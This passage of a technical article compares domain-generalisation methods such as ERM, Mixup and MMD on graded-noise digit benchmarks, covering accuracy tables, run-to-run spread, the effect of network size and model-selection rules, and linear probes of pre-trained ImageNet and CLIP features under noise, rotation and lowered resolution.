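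The experiment used no data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images such as crops or added blur. This avoids exposing the models to the higher noise levels during training, which an augmentation that adds noise would do. But it also makes ERM weaker than the version a practitioner would use. The comparison is also unequal, because inter-domain Mixup blends images as part of the method and so gets a kind of augmentation that ERM lacks.

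### Accuracy at each level

For each method, the following table gives the accuracy in per cent of the networks that did best on clean digits. Choosing them this way requires no images noisier than the training data. Of the ten methods, only marginal transfer learning (MTL) is new here, and it gives the classifier a summary of the whole domain along with each image. The last column gives the amount of noise at which accuracy crosses 50%.

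| Method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | σ at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL | 99.2 | 99.0 | 97.7 | 81.0 | 45.2 | 21.1 | 12.7 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 0.31 |
| ERM | 99.4 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 82.7 | 48.4 | 22.0 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 0.32 |
| GroupDRO | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 85.1 | 50.7 | 24.2 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 0.32 |
| IRM | 99.1 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 83.6 | 53.4 | 25.1 | 12.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 0.33 |
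| DANN | 97.5 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 85.6 | 57.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 | 16.7 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 0.35 |
| VREx | 99.2 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 88.1 | 59.8 | 32.0 | 18.6 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 0.35 |
| IB-IRM | 99.1 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 78.6 | 54.1 | 36.6 | 26.3 | 21.0 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 0.42 |
| MMD | 99.4 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 96.2 | 82.8 | 56.1 | 34.4 | 23.4 | 17.0 | 15.3 | 14.6 | 0.42 |
| CondCAD | 99.4 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 80.6 | 57.4 | 38.7 | 26.1 | 19.2 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 0.43 |
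| Mixup | 99.5 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 93.8 | 81.1 | 64.7 | 49.5 | 38.7 | 30.2 | 25.6 | 21.4 | 0.48 |

ERM loses only two points up to level 2, although that level has twice as much noise as anything in its training data. Then it loses 15, 34 and 26 points in three consecutive steps. This stretch, from σ = 0.16 to σ = 0.40, is its *breaking point*, the range of severity in which accuracy collapses, and it accounts for 84% of everything ERM loses between clean digits and level 10. From level 7 on, ERM is guessing. (The ten digits are not equally common in MNIST, so a network that gives the same answer to every test image scores anywhere from 8.9% to 11.4%.)

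Mixup's accuracy falls more evenly than ERM's. Its largest loss in a single step is 16 points, less than half of ERM's, and at level 10 its accuracy is still twice what guessing would give. Between levels 4 and 6, ERM loses 35 points and Mixup loses 32. But ERM starts from only 48%, so it loses 92% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 44% for Mixup.

The methods have similar accuracy at levels 0 and 1. On clean digits, all except DANN are within half a point of each other. The gaps at level 2 are also small in points, but ERM's error rate is already about twice MMD's, at 2.7% against 1.2%. At level 3 the error rates are 17% and 4%. The difference between the two methods is therefore clear in their error rates well before ERM's accuracy curve visibly bends.

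DANN is the only method in the table that trades accuracy on easy images for robustness. It is 1.8 points below ERM on clean digits and 1.3 points below at level 2, but overtakes it at level 3.

The ranking of methods on NoisyMNIST depends on the noise level, so a test at only one level would give a poor picture. At level 3, Mixup ranks eighth among the 28 methods, behind MMD, CondCAD, IB-IRM and four others that match features across domains. At level 6, it leads the second-best method by 11 points. At level 9, most methods are so close to guessing that a ranking would mean little. *MNIST-C* (2019), an earlier collection of damaged digits, does use a single level for each type of damage. It started with 31 types of adjustable severity, then fixed each at a level chosen to lower accuracy without changing the digit's identity.

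Two methods failed altogether. IGA, which penalises differences between the gradients of the training domains, scored 17.9% on clean digits and fell gradually to 12.7% at level 10. This five-point drop is the smallest of any method, and IGA is slightly ahead of ERM at level 6, but it loses so little only because its accuracy was close to chance from the start. The other method, Transfer, averaged 31.3% on clean digits with a standard deviation of 33.8, a pattern that arises when one network learns the task and the others do little better than guessing.

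### Where accuracy crosses 50%

The crossing points in the last column come from linear interpolation between neighbouring levels. ERM's accuracy is 82.7% at level 3 and 48.4% at level 4, so it crosses 50% at level 3 + 32.7/34.4 = 3.95. Multiplying by 0.08 gives σ = 0.32. For Mixup, the same calculation between levels 5 and 6 gives 5.96, or σ = 0.48, so it takes about one and a half times as much noise to bring Mixup down to 50% as it does ERM. These values are for white digits on black, which have the highest contrast possible, and would not hold for photographs, where the VGG-16 network that Geirhos and colleagues tested was already below 50% at a noise width of 0.1.

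Of the 26 methods that learned the task, ERM is the second to cross, negligibly later than MTL. The order of the others follows the families of methods fairly closely.

Methods that work on the losses or gradients of the training domains cross early. GroupDRO crosses at 0.32, IRM at 0.33 and VREx at 0.35. ANDMask and SANDMask, which keep only the weight updates on which the training domains agree, cross at 0.32 and 0.33. One would expect this from the formulas for the risk penalties, because the network classifies about 99% of the digits correctly in both training domains, so the penalties have almost nothing to act on.

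Spectral decoupling (0.32) and representation self-challenging (0.34) are also in the early group, which suggests that the extra features they make the model use are as sensitive to noise as the first ones.

Feature alignment does much better. CORAL crosses at 0.38, CAD at 0.39, MMD at 0.42 and CondCAD at 0.43. Two variants of CausIRL, which also matches feature distributions, cross at 0.40 and 0.41. The adversarial methods are the exception, with 0.35 for DANN and 0.36 for a version of it that aligns the features separately for each digit. The features that the alignment methods match between clean and slightly noisy digits evidently still match to a considerable extent at σ = 0.32, where MMD has 83% accuracy. By level 8, MMD's accuracy has fallen to 17%.

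The information bottleneck also helps with both ERM and IRM. Adding it moves the crossing from 0.32 to 0.37 for ERM and from 0.33 to 0.42 for IRM. Since IRM alone is hardly better than ERM, the bottleneck is probably the main reason IB-IRM's accuracy falls late.

Mixup is the last method to cross, possibly for reasons that have little to do with domains. Blending digits produces faded, overlapping images with low contrast and clutter, as clipped noise does, so Mixup's training images resemble the test images more than clean digits do. The two training domains look almost the same, so blending digits from a single pooled dataset might work just as well. Without a run that tests this, Mixup's lead is evidence that blending images helps, but it provides little evidence about the value of domain labels.

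### How much the networks of one method differ

Networks trained in the same way can differ widely in accuracy, which the averages don't show. These are the standard deviations, in percentage points, at the levels where they matter most. At levels 0 to 2, all ten methods have standard deviations of 0.7 or less.

| Method | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL | 4.6 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
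| ERM | 3.9 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| GroupDRO | 2.9 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| IRM | 5.5 | 9.5 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| DANN | 6.5 | 14.7 | 12.4 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| VREx | 5.7 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| IB-IRM | 1.6 | 8.7 | 16.9 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 13.2 |
| MMD | 1.1 | 5.8 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| CondCAD | 1.4 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 7.8 |
| Mixup | 2.3 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

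The accuracy of ERM's networks has a standard deviation of 0.07 points on clean digits and 9.9 points at level 4. These networks should differ only by chance, so the same training procedure can evidently produce classifiers that are equally good on clean digits but very unequal on noisy ones. Clean accuracy can identify failed runs, but using it to choose among the other ERM networks is close to choosing at random, because an accuracy of 99.4% on 10,000 test images has a sampling error of about 0.08 points, as large as the differences between the selected networks.

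Selecting on clean digits may also bias the results for the other methods. If a strong penalty slightly lowers clean accuracy, selection will favour the runs that happened to draw a weak penalty, and these resemble ERM. The table may therefore understate what some methods can do. The order of the methods does change when networks are chosen by their accuracy on noisier digits, or when a larger network is used.

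The standard deviations are largest where the curves are steep, because a small difference in the noise level at which two networks break down becomes a large difference in accuracy there. Around level 4, ERM loses about 30 points per level, so a spread of 9.9 points corresponds to a third of a level, or 0.03 in σ. With the spreads converted this way, the crossing points are 0.32 ± 0.03 for ERM, 0.33 ± 0.03 for IRM, 0.35 ± 0.03 for VREx, 0.42 ± 0.04 for MMD, 0.42 ± 0.06 for IB-IRM, 0.43 ± 0.05 for CondCAD and 0.48 ± 0.05 for Mixup.

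Differences of this kind also make the average curve less steep than the individual networks' curves. If two networks each fall from 90% to 20% in one step, but one does so a level later, their average falls by 35 points twice. IB-IRM's average of 36.6% at level 6, with a standard deviation of 20.2, probably combines networks that still recognise most digits with others that do little better than guessing.

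One way to judge a method's lead over ERM is to compare it with the combined standard deviation, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. At level 4, six of the 27 methods lead by more than twice this amount: MMD, Mixup, CondCAD, IB-IRM and the two variants of CausIRL. MMD leads by 34.5 points, with a combined standard deviation of 11.5. VREx leads by 11.5 points, with a combined standard deviation of 15.6, so a single VREx network could easily do worse than a single ERM network. The leads of IRM, GroupDRO and DANN are even smaller relative to their combined standard deviations, and MTL trails ERM by a trivial amount.

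This is a strict criterion. An average over several networks is more precise than the result from any one of them, and VREx may well be somewhat better than ERM on average. But someone who trains and deploys a single network gets one draw from the distribution, so the spread matters more to them than the average.

The order among the late-falling methods is less certain than their lead over ERM. MMD is slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4, but Mixup leads from level 5 onwards, by up to 15 points at levels 6 and 7, or about one combined standard deviation. The differences between MMD, CondCAD and IB-IRM are all much smaller.

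All these numbers come from one study using one set of digits. Li and colleagues presented a shorter version of it at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on distribution shifts. The broad division into early and late methods is clear enough in the data, but the order within each group might be different with other digits or with noise that isn't clipped.

### Adding noise levels to the training data

Training on only levels 0 and 1 gives models a narrow range to extrapolate from. When Li and colleagues included more noise levels in training, the gaps between models shrank, and so did the advantage of domain-generalisation methods over ERM. The total number of images stayed the same because the 60,000 originals are divided among the training domains, so with five levels each would get 12,000 instead of 30,000.

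This result makes sense for the alignment methods, because ERM learns much of the same tolerance to noise directly if the noisier digits are in the training data. A special training method is then largely a substitute for missing data, and its value depends on how much is missing.

In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained networks with ERM on clean digits and one noisier level, varying that level and averaging over 20 networks in each case. For NoisyMNIST, training on strong noise generally also protects against milder noise that the network has not seen. Networks that are more accurate on the strongest noise are also more accurate on the levels in between. Someone preparing a classifier for noise of unknown strength could therefore collect only clean and very noisy images.

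Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on RotatedMNIST, a second series in which they turned the digits in steps of 10 degrees up to 80, with different results. When the additional training digits were turned a long way, robustness to the strongest rotation no longer guaranteed robustness to milder ones. At the smallest angles, these networks could do worse than networks trained on upright digits alone. A larger network showed much the same pattern. When the training data consisted of upright digits and digits turned by 80 degrees, most domain-generalisation methods gave only limited improvement.

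A likely reason for the contrast is that a mildly noisy digit is a clearer version of a very noisy one, so features that survive heavy noise also survive light noise. A digit turned by 30 degrees has no such relation to one turned by 80 degrees, and its strokes run in directions that occur in neither training domain. A network can learn the upright and strongly turned digits as two separate sets of shapes without learning anything about the angles in between.

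## How network size and model selection change the ranking

The ranking of the methods on noisy digits comes from one small network and one rule for choosing which trained networks to report. Li and colleagues also tested a larger network, which nearly reversed the ranking, and a different selection rule, which mostly preserved it but could halve Mixup's lead over ERM.

### The same digits with a larger network

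ResNet-50 is a standard image network with about 25 million parameters, nearly 70 times as many as the small network. Li and colleagues trained it from random weights 20 times with each method. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ERM and eight domain-generalisation methods. Each figure is the average for the three networks, out of 20, that scored highest at level 4.

| Method | Small network, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
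|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |
| IB-IRM | 86.1 | 68.9 | 54.6 | 91.0 | 59.5 | 30.1 |
| VREx | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| RSC | 84.3 | 61.4 | 39.6 | 88.4 | 64.6 | 39.2 |
| IRM | 78.7 | 57.6 | 38.0 | 95.7 | 82.4 | 56.6 |
| SD | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| GroupDRO | 74.0 | 50.3 | 29.9 | 82.4 | 53.1 | 30.5 |
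| ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |

At level 6, the four best methods on the small network each lose at least 24 points on ResNet-50, while SD, ERM and IRM gain 19 to 41 points. VREx drops from fourth place to last, and SD rises from seventh to first. The rank correlation between the two orders (1 if identical, −1 if reversed) is −0.65 at level 6 and −0.52 at level 4. Nine methods are too few to prove that larger networks reverse the order in general, but someone who chose Mixup because of the small-network results would get 27% accuracy at level 6 with ResNet-50, compared with an average of 40% across all nine methods.

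ERM improves so much with the larger network that the specialised methods look less impressive. At level 4, ERM on ResNet-50 beats every method on the small network. It ties with Mixup on the small network at level 5 and falls clearly behind only at level 6.

VREx's fall in accuracy is the best-supported part of the reversal. Its three best ResNet-50 networks have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points at level 4, so none of the 20 can have scored much above 67%. This is odd, because VREx with a very small penalty weight is practically the same as ERM, whose best networks reached 97%. Either the random search never tried a weak enough penalty, or some other detail of the training lowered VREx's accuracy. The result may therefore reflect the settings more than the VREx objective.

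CAD's three selected networks vary widely at level 4, averaging 78.8% with a standard deviation of 19.6. Since no accuracy can exceed 100%, the weakest of the three must have scored below 62%, and so must the 17 networks that did worse. Mixup's deficit at level 6 is less certain than VREx's, because Mixup trails ERM by 28 points with a combined standard deviation of 20.

Which method falls fastest on ResNet-50 depends on the measure. From level 4 to level 5, Mixup loses 36 points of accuracy and VREx loses 33, but VREx loses a larger share of its accuracy above chance (60%, compared with 48% for Mixup).

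The two experiments differed in more than network size. For ResNet-50, Li and colleagues enlarged the digits from 28 to 224 pixels across and allowed up to 10,000 training steps instead of 5,000. If they added the noise before enlarging the digits, each noisy pixel became a blotch about eight pixels wide, which would affect the network's first layers differently from single-pixel noise. Training the small network on enlarged digits would show how much the enlargement matters.

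ResNet-50 did worse when trained on Mixup's blended images than when trained without blending. This reversal also weakens one explanation for Mixup's lead on the small network, which is that its faded, overlapping training images resemble noisy ones.

Li and colleagues also tried EfficientNet-b0, a mid-sized network with 5.3 million parameters. They pooled the networks from all methods and looked at the best ones for each noise level. Under strong noise, these networks differ less in accuracy with the two larger architectures than with the small one. But the networks that do best under mild noise still tend to fall behind others under strong noise.

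### Three selection rules

Twenty training runs produce 20 different networks, and researchers need a rule for choosing which to report or deploy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain-generalisation method without such a rule is incomplete. They point out that choosing settings is itself a learning problem and requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. DomainBed includes three such rules.

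*Training-domain validation* holds back part of the data from each training domain, pools these parts, and picks the network with the highest accuracy on them. This makes sense if the test data resemble the training data.

*Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* tests each candidate setting on domains that the network has not seen. For each setting, the researcher trains several networks, each without one of the training domains, and measures their accuracy on the missing domain. The setting with the best average is then used to train a final network on all the training domains. This makes sense if the test domain is like another random draw from the population that supplied the training domains, but a very noisy test domain is not like that when the training domains are all nearly clean. The method also has a problem when there are only two training domains, as in the main noisy-digit experiment.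 Leaving one out leaves a single domain, so VREx has no variance to penalise, CORAL has nothing to align, and the results cannot show which penalty weight works best.

*Test-domain validation*, also known as oracle selection, picks the network that does best on held-out data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark methods, but they report results for it, limiting each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain, one per hyperparameter setting, and using only the final checkpoint of each training run. They note that the results can be too high because the rule uses test data, or too low because it limits the number of evaluations.

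On the seven datasets, ERM averages 67.0% with training-domain validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out and 68.9% with the oracle. These differences are larger than most differences between methods. The selection rule can also change whether a method seems useful. IRM trails ERM by about one point under the first two rules but leads by 0.3 under the oracle. That lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, and on the other six datasets IRM is 1.8 points behind. On Colored MNIST, the oracle gives IRM 70.2% and ERM 58.5%, while training-domain validation gives both about 52%. Training-domain validation favours the wrong networks, those that rely on colour, because colour still predicts the label in the validation data.

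### Selection on noisy digits

Li and colleagues choose networks by their accuracy at a particular noise level. Choosing on clean digits is close to training-domain validation, while choosing at level 4 in order to report accuracy at level 4 is a form of oracle selection. Choosing at level 2 lies in between, because it takes labelled images that are noisier than the training data but much less noisy than the target. These are the accuracies at level 4 on the small network, in per cent:

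| Method | Chosen at level 0 | Chosen at level 2 | Chosen at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 81.1 | 87.9 | 93.2 |
| IB-IRM | 78.6 | 76.8 | 86.1 |
| CAD | 77.7 | 80.5 | 94.1 |
| VREx | 59.8 | 69.8 | 90.1 |
| RSC | 55.9 | 60.1 | 84.3 |
| IRM | 53.4 | 56.7 | 78.7 |
| GroupDRO | 50.7 | 58.9 | 74.0 |
| SD | 49.8 | 70.7 | 81.7 |
| ERM | 48.4 | 64.9 | 77.8 |

Mixup's lead over ERM shrinks from 33 points to 23 and then to 15. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since a method that starts at 81% cannot gain more than 19 points. ERM makes 2.7 times as many errors as Mixup when models are selected by clean accuracy and 3.3 times as many when they are selected by accuracy at level 4, so Mixup's relative advantage grows. The ranking of the methods changes much less across selection criteria than between the two networks, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the first and last columns.

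Averaging the best three of 20 networks favours methods whose results vary widely. If a method's accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best three of 20 average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a network trained with either of two methods scores 60% on average, but the standard deviation is 5 points for one method and 15 for the other. Their best three networks would average about 67% and 82%.

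The selected networks do cope better with noise, although they are not typical of ERM. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error at 78% accuracy is only 0.4 points, so luck on those images does not explain ERM's rise from 48% to 78%. The rise is also larger than the rule of thumb predicts. ERM's clean-selected networks have a standard deviation of 9.9 points at level 4, which would put the best three of 20 near 63%. ERM's runs therefore probably vary more than those networks do.

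The middle column is the most useful for practice. Choosing the model at level 2 instead of level 0 raises ERM's accuracy at level 4 by 17 points without changing the training. A modest set of labelled, mildly noisy images could thus help as much as some of the special methods. But IB-IRM loses two points, and at level 6 ERM improves only from 13% to 17%.

The selection rule determines which method ranks first under the strongest noise. When Li and colleagues select networks by accuracy at the worst level, CAD is the best method at level 10 and ERM the worst. When they select by clean accuracy, Mixup leads at level 10 with 21.4%, and CAD scores 11.6%, barely better than guessing. Evidently a few CAD networks resist heavy noise very well, but they are not the ones with the highest clean accuracy. Selection at level 4 does not find them either, since the CAD networks chosen there are 11 points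 behind Mixup at level 6. CAD's first place at level 10 is therefore of little use without labelled, very noisy images for choosing the network.

### Clean accuracy as a guide to accuracy under shift

Selecting on clean data works if the networks that do better there also do better on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this is often true to a remarkable degree. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. For many pairs of datasets the points lie close to a straight line:

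$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{in}})$$

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and α and β are constants for the pair. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a step from 98% to 99% becomes about eleven times as large as one from 50% to 51%.

R² measures the fit as the share of the variation that the line accounts for. It was 0.997 between CIFAR-10 and a newly collected set of similar photographs, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a network's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but hardly ever away from it. If this held everywhere, choosing the most accurate model would be the best way to choose a robust one.

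Miller and colleagues also report exceptions, including Gaussian noise, the disturbance used in NoisyMNIST, and Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance level) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. The variation remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced it but did not remove it.

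The noisy digits fit this pattern of exceptions. ERM and Mixup both have clean accuracies between 99.3% and 99.5%, yet differ by 33 points at level 4. No rising line could pass near all the methods, because IB-IRM is slightly less accurate than ERM on clean digits and 30 points more accurate at level 4. Miller and colleagues compared a wider range of models, from weak classifiers to strong ones. A line can fit such a range very well and still give a developer little help in choosing the most robust of several networks that all score about 99%.

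Evidence from a wider set of tasks is more mixed. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned over 31,000 networks of nine architectures, all pre-trained on ImageNet, and compared their accuracies on 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. On some pairs, such as clip art and sketches in DomainNet, accuracy under shift rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy. On others, networks with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy performed very differently under shift, as when networks trained on the sketches in PACS classified its photographs. In a third group, every network failed on the shifted data, whatever its in-distribution accuracy, and in a fourth, the two accuracies were almost unrelated.

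In these experiments, shifted accuracy never systematically fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. Averaged over all tasks, in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor of shifted accuracy among the measures that need only one dataset, though accuracy on a different shifted dataset was a better predictor still. Accuracy on images artificially damaged by noise or blur added little to clean accuracy as a predictor of performance under natural shifts. Selecting networks on noisy images may therefore help against noise, but there is less reason to expect it to help with a new hospital or camera.

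Wenzel and colleagues doubt that the vertical lines come from saturation, where the original task is so easy that all networks reach the ceiling and their differences disappear. They argue that the same architectures should then come out best on every shifted dataset, whereas the order they observed seemed largely random. On the noisy digits, saturation probably does play a part. Level 2 is only slightly harder than clean digits, yet choosing networks by their level 2 accuracy already gives much better ERM networks.

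### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would fix the selection rule before anyone sees the test results and give every method the same data for selection. It would report the accuracy of all runs, or at least their average and spread, alongside the accuracy of the selected runs. It would also cover several architectures and tune each method separately for each one, since a penalty weight that suits a small network may work badly in a large one.

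Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also drew new settings, initial weights and data splits for each of the three repetitions of their study, so their error bars include random variation from the search. Three such repetitions for the 28 methods on noisy digits, each with 20 runs per method on each of three architectures, would require training 5,040 networks, about a ninth of the number they trained for DomainBed. Testing at additional noise levels would require no more training.

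The recent paper *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* meets some of these conditions. In its 384 runs, the researchers checked each network every 200 steps and kept the version with the highest average validation accuracy on the three training domains. They recorded test accuracy during training but did not use it for selection. They averaged over all four random seeds instead of picking the best, and they list the result for every test domain and seed.

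One of the researchers' conclusions depends on whether they use the selected networks or those from the last training step. They compared a version of their method that learns a separate scaling factor for each domain with one that learns a single shared factor. With the selected networks, the two versions were equivalent to within one percentage point on average, but the results from the last step did not support that conclusion. All 384 runs used a pre-trained ResNet-50, so the study could not have detected a reversal between architectures like the one on noisy digits.

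## Pre-trained models under graded noise, rotation and loss of resolution

The networks in the noisy-digit experiments all started from random weights, but developers often start from a network pre-trained on a large image collection and reuse its features. Li and colleagues tested how well such features work as shift increases. They used networks pre-trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories, and CLIP networks, which were pre-trained on about 400 million pairs of images and text. Each came in two designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

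They adapted these networks by *linear probing*, which keeps the network's own weights fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top of its features. For comparison, they trained the same two designs from random weights, adjusting every weight. The pre-trained networks had therefore been trained on many more images than the others, but could not adapt their features to the task. The experiment did not include a pre-trained network with all its weights fine-tuned, which would have separated the effects of these two differences.

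### Digits, with clean training only

These are the percentage accuracies of probes trained only on clean, upright digits, averaged over three runs. The noise levels are those of NoisyMNIST, and each rotation level adds 10 degrees.

| Shift and features | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: ImageNet ResNet-50 | 98.4 | 39.8 | 24.8 | 16.7 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
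| Noise: CLIP ResNet-50 | 98.1 | 55.4 | 35.9 | 26.4 | 21.1 | 18.1 | 15.8 | 14.1 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 12.1 |
| Noise: ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 98.4 | 69.7 | 51.7 | 36.1 | 25.6 | 17.6 | 13.5 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Noise: CLIP ViT-B/32 | 98.8 | 89.7 | 71.2 | 48.2 | 31.2 | 21.7 | 16.3 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 11.2 |
| Rotation: ImageNet ResNet-50 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 94.7 | 89.2 | 80.3 | 68.1 | 55.0 | 44.5 | 38.6 | 36.5 | 34.3 |
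| Rotation: CLIP ResNet-50 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 93.4 | 83.6 | 69.6 | 55.4 | 44.8 | 40.5 | 38.0 | 37.9 | 34.2 |
| Rotation: ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 90.3 | 80.8 | 68.4 | 55.7 | 46.7 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 38.9 |
| Rotation: CLIP ViT-B/32 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 87.5 | 73.9 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 37.6 | 33.3 | 32.1 | 33.3 |

Level 1 noise barely affects legibility, but it lowers the accuracy of the ImageNet ResNet-50 by 59 points and that of the CLIP ResNet-50 by 43. Li and colleagues give results for the networks trained from scratch only as a graph, but they state that CLIP fell more than 40 points further behind the scratch ResNet-50 between clean digits and level 1. The scratch network must therefore have lost less than three points.

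Accuracy falls much more slowly at first under rotation, by between 0.6 and 1.6 points over the first 10 degrees. Most of the loss comes between 30 and 70 degrees. Pre-trained networks are slightly worse than networks trained from scratch under mild and moderate rotation, but much better under strong rotation.

### Adding mild noise to the probe's training data

The collapse at level 1 largely disappears once the probe has trained on level 1 as well as clean digits:

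| Features | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 90.2 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 97.9 | 95.9 | 86.3 | 63.0 | 41.2 | 26.2 | 18.3 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 94.2 | 82.2 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 23.0 | 18.0 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 13.1 |
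| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 91.5 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 29.9 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.9 |

For the ImageNet ResNet-50, accuracy at level 1 rises from 39.8% to 97.3%. The gain is larger at level 2, at 65 points, although the probe was never trained on that much noise. It then shrinks to 46 points at level 3, 21 at level 4 and 5 at level 6. Accuracy on clean digits falls by half a point.

Since the features are the same in both tables, mild noise cannot have destroyed the information in them. Many linear classifiers can separate clean digits, and training on clean data does not favour those that also work under noise. The features do eventually lose information as the noise gets stronger. When trained on levels 0 to 4 together, the same probe reaches 87.4% at level 4, but only 54.4% at level 6 and 26.5% at level 8.

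The extra training data also change which pre-training looks better. The ViT-B/32 pre-trained with CLIP leads the one pre-trained on ImageNet by about 20 points at levels 1 and 2 when both are trained only on clean data, but trails it by 13 points at levels 3 and 4 when level 1 is added to the training data.

The accuracy of the small network trained from scratch with ERM on the same two levels fell below 50% at a noise width of 0.32, and that of the four probes did so at widths between 0.27 and 0.35. So once the training data include a little noise, frozen features learned from photographs tolerate about as much noise as features a small network learned from the digits.

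### Birds under noise and lowered resolution

Handwritten digits look nothing like most of the pictures in either pre-training set. Li and colleagues therefore also used photographs of 15 bird species from ImageNet. NoisyImageNet15 adds the same amounts of noise as NoisyMNIST. LR-ImageNet15 lowers the resolution by shrinking each image to a width of 256 × 0.8^*d* pixels at level *d*, then enlarging it again. This leaves 205 pixels at level 1, 84 at level 5 and 27 at level 10. Guessing would give 6.7%. With clean training only, the probes score as follows:

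| Shift and features | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: ImageNet ResNet-50 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 85.5 | 75.5 | 61.7 | 47.8 | 37.1 | 29.4 | 23.9 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
| Noise: CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 77.4 | 62.5 | 46.5 | 34.5 | 26.5 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 12.4 |
| Noise: ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 85.9 | 82.2 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
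| Noise: CLIP ViT-B/32 | 94.4 | 92.1 | 88.8 | 81.9 | 72.7 | 62.9 | 53.7 | 45.5 | 39.7 | 32.3 | 27.6 |
| Resolution: ImageNet ResNet-50 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 55.8 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Resolution: CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.5 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 60.2 | 49.2 | 38.0 | 27.3 |
| Resolution: ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 98.5 | 94.2 | 93.6 | 92.2 | 90.3 | 88.4 | 85.6 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 70.9 | 59.8 |
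| Resolution: CLIP ViT-B/32 | 94.5 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 91.0 | 89.9 | 88.3 | 85.7 | 80.0 | 73.6 | 62.7 | 54.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet models are generally more robust than CLIP on both datasets, and that the gap starts small and widens. However, the comparison favours the ImageNet models because the 15 species are among the categories they were originally trained to classify.

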